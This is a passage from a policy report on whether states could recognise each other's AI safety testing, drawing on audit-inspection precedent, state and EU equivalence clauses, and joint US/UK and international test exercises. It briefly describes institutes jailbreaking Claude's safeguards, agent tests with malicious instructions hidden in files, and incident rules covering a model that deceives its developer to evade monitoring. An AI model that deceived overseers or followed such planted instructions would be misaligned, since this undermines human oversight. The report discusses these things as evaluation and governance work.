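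China kept its good standing despite its auditors' poor results because the Act's condition concerns access, not audit quality. Weak audits have separate consequences. A firm with faulty quality controls has 12 months to correct them, and the PCAOB can fine or ban auditors. It imposed fines of $940,000 on the mainland firm Shandong Haoxin and four of its auditors for offences that included falsifying an audit report, according to *Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB’s Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms*. This separation would suit AI testing between rivals, because a state that would lose recognition over a bad result would have a strong reason to prevent inspectors from finding one. If only obstruction ends recognition, the state can let a bad result come out and repair the fault.

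### The position in 2026

The arrangement was still in force in late 2026. Botic had described its basis in September 2025, saying that Chinese companies could use American markets "for as long as the PCAOB can inspect and investigate completely in China". By then, the PCAOB had reported critical findings at every mainland and Hong Kong firm it had inspected.

His speech also pointed to a weakness in the threat of delisting. About 70 companies based in mainland China had listed in the United States so far that year, and most of them used auditors outside China. The PCAOB can inspect an American or Singaporean auditor whatever Beijing decides, so a company that hires one largely escapes the threat, even though the people and records the auditor has to check may still be in China. In February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told senators that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions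 that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*).

The board's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China that October. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) calls it the first visit there by a head of the PCAOB since the agreement began. He watched an inspection in Shanghai and met the chairman of the securities regulator and a vice minister of finance in Beijing. The American side repeated that it would not lower its standards in China and that continued full access was essential. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) links the visit to closer scrutiny of the agreement in Washington. PCAOB's *All Updates and News Releases* (2026) lists no new finding of obstruction between early September and 19 November.

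### What opened the door

The PCAOB said it gained access only because of the leverage that Congress had created, according to a statement quoted in Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms*. The board has a reason to praise a law that strengthened it, but the dates support its claim. More than a decade of talks had produced little beyond the 2013 memorandum, while the Act led to inspections in under two years. The threat of a trading ban was also credible, because the law required the SEC to impose one and left it no discretion to bargain the ban away in a wider negotiation.

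China also had domestic reasons to settle. Its economy was weak in 2022, and its technology companies needed foreign capital after a long regulatory crackdown. In April of that year, months before the protocol, China's securities regulator proposed dropping the rule that Chinese officials should carry out most inspections. The penalty probably mattered more because China was already under economic pressure.

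China could grant the PCAOB's request because it covered only how auditors had checked the accounts of companies that had chosen to list in America, and companies with files too sensitive to share could delist. On 12 August 2022, two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would delist from New York. The PCAOB insisted that it could still select audits of departing companies, but their departure reduced the number of sensitive files that future inspectors would want. If states could withdraw AI models from testing in the same way, that would be more worrying, because they might withdraw the most dangerous ones.

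Holding the inspections in Hong Kong helped with the sovereignty problem. Hong Kong is Chinese territory but has its own legal system, so Beijing could allow foreign inspections there before it allowed them on the mainland. Chinese officials could also examine the audit papers before they left the mainland, which gave them a chance to remove material. The American inspectors tried to counter this by choosing which audits to review and questioning the people who had written the papers. An AI equivalent might be a test site outside the developer's home jurisdiction, where visiting testers choose the tasks and can question the engineers.

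The threat of a ban remained afterwards. The PCAOB must reconsider a finding of obstruction at least once a year and can make a new one whenever access fails. Two years of obstruction now lead to a ban. This gives Chinese authorities a reason to cooperate every year, which a permanent approval in December 2022 would have weakened by giving them what they wanted all at once.

### Leverage over AI developers

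A sceptic can fairly object that AI testers lack the leverage that American audit inspectors had. Chinese companies wanted American investors, and the United States could bar them from its stock exchanges without too much harm to itself. Leading American AI developers do not offer their models in China, and Chinese developers earn little in the United States, so neither government gains much by threatening to shut out the other's products, and no such threat backs their AI dialogue.

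A ban is weaker still against a model with published weights, since people can run their own copies. Testers can download the model too, so they need the developer's permission less, but they still lack the records of how the developer trained and tested it. If a company keeps a model for its own use, testers need its permission for everything, and the company has no foreign sales of that model to lose.

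The aircraft case suggests that third countries could use their buying power to get AI developers to accept foreign testers. China had leverage over Boeing because its airlines had bought a quarter of the MAX fleet, which it could ground, and because Boeing needed the CAAC's approval to deliver more. Large markets that both American and Chinese developers wanted to enter could similarly make access for foreign testers a condition of sale. Developers that refused would lose those sales, and neither government would have to make the first concession to the other.

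The penalty might also need to be larger than it was for audits. An inspector who reads work papers learns how an auditor checked last year's accounts, which is of little use to a competitor. A tester with deep access to a frontier model may learn how to build one, or how to break its safeguards. Governments might rather be shut out of a market than let a rival look that closely. They are more likely to agree to narrower requests, such as letting foreign testers watch one test for one danger.

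## Equivalence clauses in AI laws

A few AI laws accept another authority's rules or assessors if they are equivalent. Under the American laws, a state relies on the federal government, while the European laws cover uses of AI such as medical devices. No AI law in force appears to require a regulator to accept a foreign government's evaluation of a frontier model.

### California's clause

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers, meaning anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. These incidents include deaths or injuries from the theft of a model's weights or from a loss of control over the model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this markedly raises the risk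 of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

California's SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's own incident reporting rules. The federal text must set standards for incident reporting that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require reporting to California.

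A developer that wants to use the alternative declares this to the office. California then treats the developer as complying with the state's reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If the developer fails to meet that standard, it violates California law. A large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, risks a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report an incident. The arrangement ends if the developer withdraws its declaration or the office revokes the designation, which it must do if the federal text no longer meets the conditions.

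A federal test of the model does not replace a large developer's other duties. The developer still has to publish a safety framework, report on each new model and send the office summaries of the risks from its internal use of models.

All five parts of an "as long as" clause are present. The condition is that two texts are equivalent, so the office compares the federal document's requirements with California's. It need not find out whether a federal agency reads the reports or punishes anyone for failing to send them. The European Commission's adequacy decisions have to meet a harder test, because the foreign privacy rules must also work in practice.

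The presumption covers only the adequacy of the federal rule, not the developer's compliance with it. Once the office has designated a rule, nobody reassesses its adequacy each time a developer uses it. Rebuttal in an individual case is therefore simple, because a missed federal report is a violation whether or not it was "manifest" or part of a general decline. For the federal rule as a whole, any fall below substantial equivalence rebuts the presumption, which is a much lower threshold than the one in Solange II.

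The office decides for itself, with no joint committee and no federal say. After a revocation, California's own reporting duties apply again.

The best feature of the drafting is that the office can choose whether to make a designation but has a legal duty to revoke one. The Commission kept approving American privacy protection partly because withdrawal was costly, and a duty to withdraw makes such delay harder to defend. But SB 53 sets no date for reviewing a designation and doesn't require the office to monitor the federal rule. It also leaves open whether a designation covers later versions of the federal text. A federal agency can rewrite a guidance document quickly, and developers that had opted in could claim to be covered until the office acted.

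Rival countries could usefully copy California's rule that breaking the federal standard also breaks state law, which lets California sue even if the federal government does not act. A country that accepted a rival's testing rules could then use its own law to punish a developer that skipped the tests, if the developer did business there and the country found out. California might not find out about a violation, since it need not receive the reports.

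### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, deals with that problem. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) repeats California's clause almost word for word, but requires a developer that follows the federal rule to send the state a copy of each incident report when it sends the original to Washington. The governor signed the bill on 27 March (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026). New York would learn about incidents from the copies and get some evidence of whether the federal rule still works.

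The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls the clause "federal reciprocity", although the federal government accepts nothing in return.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. A federal rule with a ten-day deadline would be stricter than California's and probably not equivalent to New York's. Two states with nearly identical equivalence clauses could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about the same federal rule.

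Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, was the first state law to require independent audits of frontier AI safety, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its equivalence clause, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, is also the broadest, because a developer that meets a designated federal standard counts as complying with the whole Act, not only with the part on incidents. The conditions are correspondingly stricter, since the federal text must match Illinois on incident reporting, address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way, and require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

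The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of the bill, gives an idea of what a federal audit would have to match. Every year from 2028, an outside auditor would check whether the developer had followed its safety framework and met its disclosure duties. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the findings. The auditor would see unredacted versions of what the developer had published. No federal test of a model's abilities would be equivalent, because the audit examines the company's conduct.

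The conditions in the Illinois clause cover incidents, risk and audits but leave out whistleblowers, whom the Act also protects. On a literal reading, a developer could follow a federal law that doesn't protect whistleblowers and still count as complying with the whole Act, though a court might well read the clause more narrowly.

The other gap concerns withdrawal. If the federal rule falls short, the state agency must issue "updated guidance documents" on its website, but the clause mentions only the developer's own withdrawal as ending the arrangement. A federal rule that the agency removes from its list presumably no longer protects anyone, but a developer could argue that it does. California's text rules out that argument, and a clause between rivals should too.

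The three states have had little to designate so far. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* describes federal action on AI regulation as absent, and no state appears to have designated a federal text. Guidance documents can qualify, so President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI might still lead to a text that the states could designate, if that text dealt with incidents. Illinois would be the hardest state to satisfy. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) considers the Illinois Act more burdensome than the administration seems to want state laws to be, particularly because of its audit requirements.

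The drafting of these clauses is useful for rival states because a US state that disagrees with Washington about AI has reason to define exactly what it will accept and when it will stop accepting it. The clauses are weaker evidence of trust between rivals, since a state and the federal government share a constitution and federal law can override state law.

### A bill that looked to Europe

Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have given weight to a foreign regime. It would have protected a developer from liability if its model caused or materially enabled a catastrophe, defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, the developer must not have acted intentionally or recklessly and must have published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

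A developer with a similar protocol could instead meet the publication requirements by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice, or by signing an agreement giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. Complying with another state's substantially similar framework would also count.

Illinois would be giving a lot in return for very little. To be protected, a developer would only have to accept the European requirements or agree to federal testing, and that agreement would count even if its model did badly in the tests. The bill also gives Illinois no power to stop accepting the European requirements if the EU weakens them. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports the bill. The last action listed in the Illinois General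 Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) is the bill's return to the Senate's Assignments committee on 22 May.

In Congress, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals would each create a federal regulator for frontier AI and a system of evaluations. None had become law by early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), none would override stronger state laws, so if one passed with rules on incident reporting, the states would have to make their first decisions about equivalence. None appears to give legal weight to a foreign evaluation, although a minor clause in a draft is easy to miss.

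The U.S. state laws in force do not give foreign evaluations such weight either. California and New York require large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess a new model. A developer could mention a test by Britain's AISI in that disclosure, but the test would not relieve it of any duty.

### European clauses for high-risk systems

The equivalence clauses in the EU's AI Act are in its chapter on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which include frontier models.

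Some high-risk systems need approval from a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has authorised. *Article 39* of the EU AI Act allows a body in a non-EU country to do this work if the EU has an agreement with that country. The body must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies, such as competence and independence, or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance".

Article 39 of the AI Act offers a different kind of recognition from California's. An American laboratory authorised under it would check the system against the AI Act, not American law, so the laboratory has to be equivalent rather than the rules. California compares the rules and leaves the federal government to apply them. Rivals might find the European version easier to accept because each keeps its own safety standard, but they would still have to trust the other's laboratory to report what it found.

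Recital 127 in the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39*, supports such agreements and links them to the EU's commitments under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade. The EU has older agreements of this type with several countries, including the United States, for goods such as telecommunications equipment, but none appears to cover the AI Act. The EU has some time to negotiate one, because the main duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

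The other clause came with the Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026. It covers AI systems that are high-risk because they are, or are part of, a product that EU safety law already covers. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the EU may limit particular AI Act requirements for these systems if the product law gives equivalent or higher protection of health, safety or fundamental rights, and if the limits don't reduce the overall level of protection. The Commission must specify which systems and duties this affects, and on what conditions.

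The second requirement is a useful safeguard. A product law might match the AI Act on a device's physical safety but give some users less protection against discrimination. A regulator that checked only safety would find the laws equivalent and miss the weaker protection. An AI recognition clause could have the same problem if it compared only tests for biological weapons and then accepted the whole report. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on how the AI Act fits with other product laws, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

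Neither clause covers a frontier model as such. The 2026 amendment concerns only equivalence between EU laws, so a foreign law cannot qualify. Article 39 does apply to foreign bodies, but the Act does not require notified bodies to approve general-purpose models. Even if the EU made an agreement with China, it would allow a Chinese laboratory to approve a high-risk system built on a frontier model, but not the model itself.

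### What the EU requires of frontier models

Developers of the most advanced models must evaluate them and assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It says most of the relevant companies have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out how to comply.

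The Code's chapter on safety and security, published in July 2025, commits signatories to having qualified, independent outside evaluators assess their models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. A signatory may go without outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through a full assessment, or if the signatory looked for qualified evaluators early and could not find any.

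These criteria concern the evaluators' skills and independence from the company, not their nationality, so a foreign government's institute could probably qualify. But the developer's commitment to get an outside evaluation does not commit the EU to accept the evaluator's conclusions.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the EU AI Office evaluate models itself on two grounds, according to the version on ai-act-law.eu. The Office may check whether a developer is complying if the information it requested is insufficient, or investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It can also demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code, as the European Commission's *Article 92* explains.

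The EU thus has a reserve power to evaluate frontier models itself, though it does not formally recognize foreign evaluations. Because it has not promised to presume that a foreign evaluation is adequate, it has no presumption to rebut before running its own. A foreign institute's work may influence the AI Office but cannot bind it.

### An American test report in Brussels

Suppose an American developer has signed the Code and wants to release a frontier model in Europe. CAISI, the US testing body, has tested the model with its safeguards reduced and reports that it gives little help with biological weapons but can carry out some serious cyberattacks. The developer sends the report to the AI Office.

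The report can replace some testing. The developer can use it as evidence of what the model can do in those two areas, and could argue that it counts as the outside evaluation the Code asks for. For it to count, CAISI would have to meet the Code's criteria, its tests would have to be thorough enough, and the tested version would have to be close enough to the one on sale. Testing with reduced safeguards helps because the model's refusals are then less likely to hide a dangerous ability.

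The report might also spare the developer an EU evaluation. If it gives the Office enough information to assess compliance, the Office can no longer justify an evaluation on the ground that its information is insufficient. The Office could still conduct one to investigate systemic risk.

The developer cannot use the report in place of its own risk assessment. The Code also requires signatories to consider loss of control over the model and harmful manipulation of people, and CAISI tested for neither. Nor does the report show whether the safeguards on the European version would stop a customer from using the model for the cyberattacks that CAISI found. The developer has to test those safeguards, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and justify the decision to the AI Office. After release, it must report serious incidents to the Office, even if it has already reported them to American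 authorities.

If a European company then builds a hiring tool on the model, the rules for high-risk systems apply to it. CAISI's findings on weapons and cyberattacks would be almost irrelevant to whether the tool treats applicants fairly. Article 39 would not make CAISI a notified body, because there is no agreement and CAISI did not check the tool against EU law.

The harder case is a report that the developer is not allowed to share in full. CAISI may have classified the details of the cyber tests and given the developer only a summary. The AI Office could take the summary into account, but it could not check how hard CAISI had tried to draw out the model's abilities. After Kadi II, it could hardly defend in court a restriction based on the summary alone. It would be safer for the Office to use the summary to decide what to test and then run those tests itself under Article 92.

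## AI testing by Britain, the United States and their partners

When the EU's AI Office reads an American test report, it needs to know whether its own test would have given a similar result. Most of the public evidence on this comes from Britain, the United States and eight partners, which compared their tests of several models in 2024 and 2025. Those models are long out of date, but what made the results differ would also affect tests of newer models.

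### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The British and American institutes planned at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model under their April 2024 partnership, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. By December they had tested two models before release, OpenAI's o1 and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October.

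The institutes called these tests joint, but each used its own tasks. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, by US AISI and UK AISI (as the institutes were then called), describes the tests as "separate but complementary". To measure skill at cyberattacks, the Americans used Cybench, a set of 40 public challenges from hacking competitions. The British used 47 challenges, 32 of them privately developed, and sorted them by difficulty. Each institute also ran its tests on similar models for comparison.

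| Model | Cyber test | Score | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US, all 40 challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | British, "cybersecurity apprentice" level | 36% | 29% |
| o1 | US, all 40 challenges | 45% | 35% |
| o1 | British, "technical non-expert" level | 79% | 90% |
| o1 | British, "cybersecurity apprentice" level | 46% | 46% |

In the American test, Claude solved one fewer of the 40 challenges than the best comparison model, and in the British test it came out ahead. The institutes warned, however, that small differences might fall within the margin of error. The o1 results are harder to attribute to chance. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that o1 solved four more of the American challenges than any comparison model, but did worse than the best of them on the easier British tasks and no better on the harder ones. The two institutes used different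 tasks, so both results could be correct. But a foreign government that saw only the American result would have thought o1 a clear advance in hacking, which the British result alone would not have suggested.

The British scores also changed from one report to the next. In the Claude report, the best of the four models tested solved 36 per cent of the apprentice-level tasks. A month later, the o1 report compared o1 with the same four models, and the best of them solved 46 per cent. Both reports describe the 47 challenges in the same way, so the institute had probably changed how it ran or scored them. The best American score for those four models was 35 per cent both times.

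The institutes agreed more closely on other subjects. Both found that Claude outperformed the comparison models at software tasks, by nine percentage points in the American test and two in the British one. Both also got past its safeguards. The American institute used publicly known jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's refusals), and the British institute used both public jailbreaks and some of its own. The British institute did not publish its biology findings on Claude, so outsiders cannot compare the two institutes' results in that field.

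In their technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) state that the results do not indicate whether the model is safe or suitable for release. The o1 report has a similar disclaimer. According to that report, the tested version lacked some of the protections planned for the public version and had trouble using software tools. The institutes adapted their own software to help the model use them.

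### The same test in three countries

Institutes have to run the same test on the same model to find out whether they agree. Ten members, including the EU, did some of this testing through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States launched in May 2024. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) explains that governments hoped common definitions and procedures would give regulators a shared way to measure safety, while still letting each country decide how safe a model had to be.

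In a pilot that autumn, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had published. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, Singapore got 89.9 per cent and the United States 96.4. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the three institutes shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to limits on the length of the model's reasoning and to the way the software extracted answers from its responses. After they corrected these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2. Britain's score, at 94.8, stayed a little below the American score.

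A second disagreement remained after debugging. SQuAD2.0 is a reading test in which some questions have no answer, so a model can fail by inventing one. The United States scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3. The Americans told the model to reason step by step and spent time refining their instructions. The other two used basic instructions, though Singapore included four worked examples. The British score was roughly what a casual user might get, and the American one was closer to the model's best. Both are reasonable to measure, and the institutes found it more informative to report the range of results across methods than to pick one.

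When a foreign score differs from a state's own by several points, the state cannot tell from the number alone whether the cause is an error or a different method. The three institutes could tell because their experts met every week and shared their code. Rivals could do the same with an open model and public benchmarks, but could hardly do so with a private test of cyberattack or weapons skills, where a wrong score would do the most harm.

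### Ten languages and the first tests of agents

For the second exercise, in February 2025, the members agreed on prompts and software for the cyber tests before starting them. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this saved time that members had spent reconciling results in the pilot.

Most of the work concerned the safeguards of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes about 700 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Some translations were incomplete. Safety results in the other languages were within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of those in English, and protection against jailbreaks was weakest.

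Grading the answers was difficult. In Cantonese, Telugu and several other languages, the models sometimes warned the user but then gave part of the harmful instructions. A third model did the first grading, and human reviewers found errors in its grades, especially in Telugu and Farsi. But there were few reviewers, and they occasionally changed their minds when they reread an item. Most of the published results also come from a single run in each language.

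The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. The United States is not listed as a participant, though the testers used CAISI's version of Cybench. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information in each of nine languages. Passing a task could mean refusing a criminal request or ignoring a malicious instruction hidden in a file. The larger of the two agents passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average, and the smaller one about 23 per cent.

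When the user's own request was harmless, both agents scored better on safety in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that analysed the Farsi results suspected that the agents were worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi because their tools failed more often. It expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable. A recognising state that saw only the pass rate could mistake this kind of weakness for a safeguard.

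Two more models judged the agents. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, they disagreed with human reviewers in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases. For most languages they were too lenient, for instance classifying a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. The human reviewers also disagreed with each other, over questions such as whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. The report gives the larger agent's English baseline as 57.1 per cent in the Canadian section but 60 per cent in the French one.

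### What changed the cyber scores

In the cyber half of the third exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office each tested the same two open models, called E and F in the report. They began from a common set-up and then changed one setting at a time. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) presents the Office's role as a contribution of technical expertise. The exercise also gave the Office practice in running the same tests as two foreign institutes.

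Most of the changes made little difference. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions had no significant effect. Doubling each attempt's text limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words) added almost no successes. The choice of benchmark mattered far more, as both models did much worse on Cybench than on Intercode, the other set of tasks.

In their detailed analysis, Seah and colleagues found that Model E got worse at higher temperatures, which make a model's output more random, while Model F hardly changed. Their list of key findings reverses the two models, and the summary on the British institute's website repeats the mistake. It was harmless, but a government that had only the summary could not have spotted it.

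Some failures came from faults in the tests. The instructions for one task named a file that did not exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A search of the Intercode transcripts found signs of faults in the test environment in 40 per cent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 per cent of Model E's. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, so the faults did not cause every one of these failures. But such faults make a model look weaker than it is, and a foreign state that accepted the score would also underestimate the model.

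### The guidance of July 2026

The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). It turned some of these lessons into its first best practice document. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, gives the document's date as 24 July.

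NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) separates the scoring of answers from the way testers obtain them. Scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria and graders. Prompts and settings need not be identical if the aim is to measure the most a model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may lower another's performance. Evaluators should record every change to the procedure, the reason for it and its effect on the results. They should also check automatic grading against human judgments on a representative sample.

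Under this guidance, the American and British methods on SQuAD2.0 could both be acceptable, provided each institute stated what it was trying to measure. Their scores would still differ by nine points, but a foreign reader would know why. That would be enough for a state that accepts data and draws its own conclusions. A state that accepts another state's conclusions would also need to know which method a rule such as "the model must score below 80" refers to.

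The guidance covers only automated tests that use existing benchmarks, most of which measure capabilities. It leaves out how to interpret results, as well as tests of safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise could not. A state deciding whether to rely on a foreign evaluation of a frontier model would care most about these subjects, but the network has not yet agreed on methods for them. AISI reports that the members will next work on common problems in evaluation, with particular attention to agents. According to UK AISI, earlier talks in San Diego also failed to settle how flexible a standard report template should be.

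### The American request of September 2026

Comparable methods are useful only if both institutes can test the model. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico cited an unnamed senior administration official and an unnamed person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

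Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, writes that the request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. The senior official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. Asked why the United States should go first, the official answered, "Because they're American companies", and said that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That claim is hard to reconcile with the British institute's record of testing American models before release. Either the Americans had previously gone first without delaying the British, or the policy was more recent than the official implied.

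A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. No American official confirmed it on the record. The White House did not respond to either outlet, Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

There is firmer evidence that Britain did not get one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In its announcement, Anthropic described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was working with the US government to widen access in the United States and abroad. The British institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model. The evidence linking Anthropic's decision to the White House request comes from Politico, which reported that the company appeared to have agreed to the request.

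The status of the models released on 22 September is less clear. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) names Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and says this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. Kelly relied on Politico for his account of the request, and neither company had replied to him when he published.

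On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, so that American developers could again give the British institute early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) is a Reuters story that cites only the Telegraph. Representatives of Trump and the two companies had not responded to Reuters. The reported reversal was therefore less well sourced than the reported request, which at least one government official had confirmed.

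### Why the ally had to wait

The security reason is a serious one, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws is dangerous to anyone who has not yet repaired them, and a government may want to protect its own systems before the model spreads. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, and while Britain waits, its defenders lack findings that American defenders can already use. A fixed delay of a few weeks would meet much of the American concern. The reported request set no time limit and required only that the US review come first.

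Britain was about as well placed as any foreign country to get access. Its institute had tested models jointly with the Americans and was, according to Bloomberg, the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. But when the developers' home government objected, at least one company seems to have complied, even though the White House apparently issued a request rather than a legal order. The British institute could not insist on access because companies had always granted it voluntarily.

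Legal powers like the EU AI Office's might not have helped much either, since the developer offered the model only to American organisations. Testers don't need a developer's invitation when a model's weights are published, which is why CAISI has been able to test Chinese models.

The weak point of a recognition arrangement is the recognising state's reserve power to check findings for itself. Britain could formally keep this power over American findings, but it could not use it if the US government decided when British testers saw the model. Britain would then have to accept CAISI's result or reject a model it had never examined. An arrangement that lets the recognising state check for itself therefore has to bind the developer's home government as well as that government's testing institute. A rival of the United States would need this commitment even more than Britain would.

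### What governments promised that autumn

Three official texts from the autumn of 2026 deal with cooperation on testing. The first, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), appeared on 21 September, three days before Politico's story. It lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and Australia were among the countries represented, but Britain, France, the United States and China were not.

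The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate common standards and ensure that countries in every region have access to "trusted evaluation". They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. The request for trusted evaluation comes closest to recognition, since a country without its own testers would have to trust someone else's. The signatories do not specify whose evaluations would count as trusted or who would decide.

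Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October, two days after the Telegraph's report. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) commits them to regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and evaluation methods. They will share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Their commitment to joint evaluation is weaker, as they are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated activities.

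Under the partnership, the two governments will work on interoperable standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". This recognition would apply to practices, such as ways of protecting model weights, so Canada could accept a British practice as sound while still insisting on its own test of a model. The commitment is modest for two close allies with no recent quarrel over AI. Distrust can hardly explain that, which suggests that the obstacle to a stronger commitment is partly the immaturity of the tests.

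The Paris declaration followed on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Early press counts of the signatories differed.

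The signatories want a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and they see a role for NAAIMES in "making evaluation methods and results more comparable". They also agree to publish their non-sensitive findings "in a standardized format to ensure comparability" and to create a public repository that could hold testing protocols and results. If they do, governments will find it much easier to see why two institutes reached different scores. But a state can still give a foreign result no weight after comparing it with its own. The commitment to publish also excludes sensitive findings, which are likely to include the most important results on cyberattacks and weapons.

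A second passage commits the signatories to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight and with independent outside evaluation. France's authority could use this wording to recognise a British standard, but it is not obliged to, and it could accept the standard and still repeat every British test. The declaration contains no equivalence test and no presumption that a foreign result is sound, so a state could ignore another's evaluation without breaking any promise in it.

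Neither the United States nor China signed the declaration. The American developers Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did, so they have made promises about outside evaluation that their government has not. Developers are to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Under this wording, if Washington repeated its September request, a company could probably comply without breaking the declaration, and the British institute would have to wait again.

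## AI testing between the United States and China

CAISI can test many leading Chinese models freely because their weights are public, but Chinese testers have poorer access to the best American models, which are closed. Researchers in each country have nevertheless tested the other's models, and in 2026 the two governments resumed talks about AI risk.

### American tests of Chinese models

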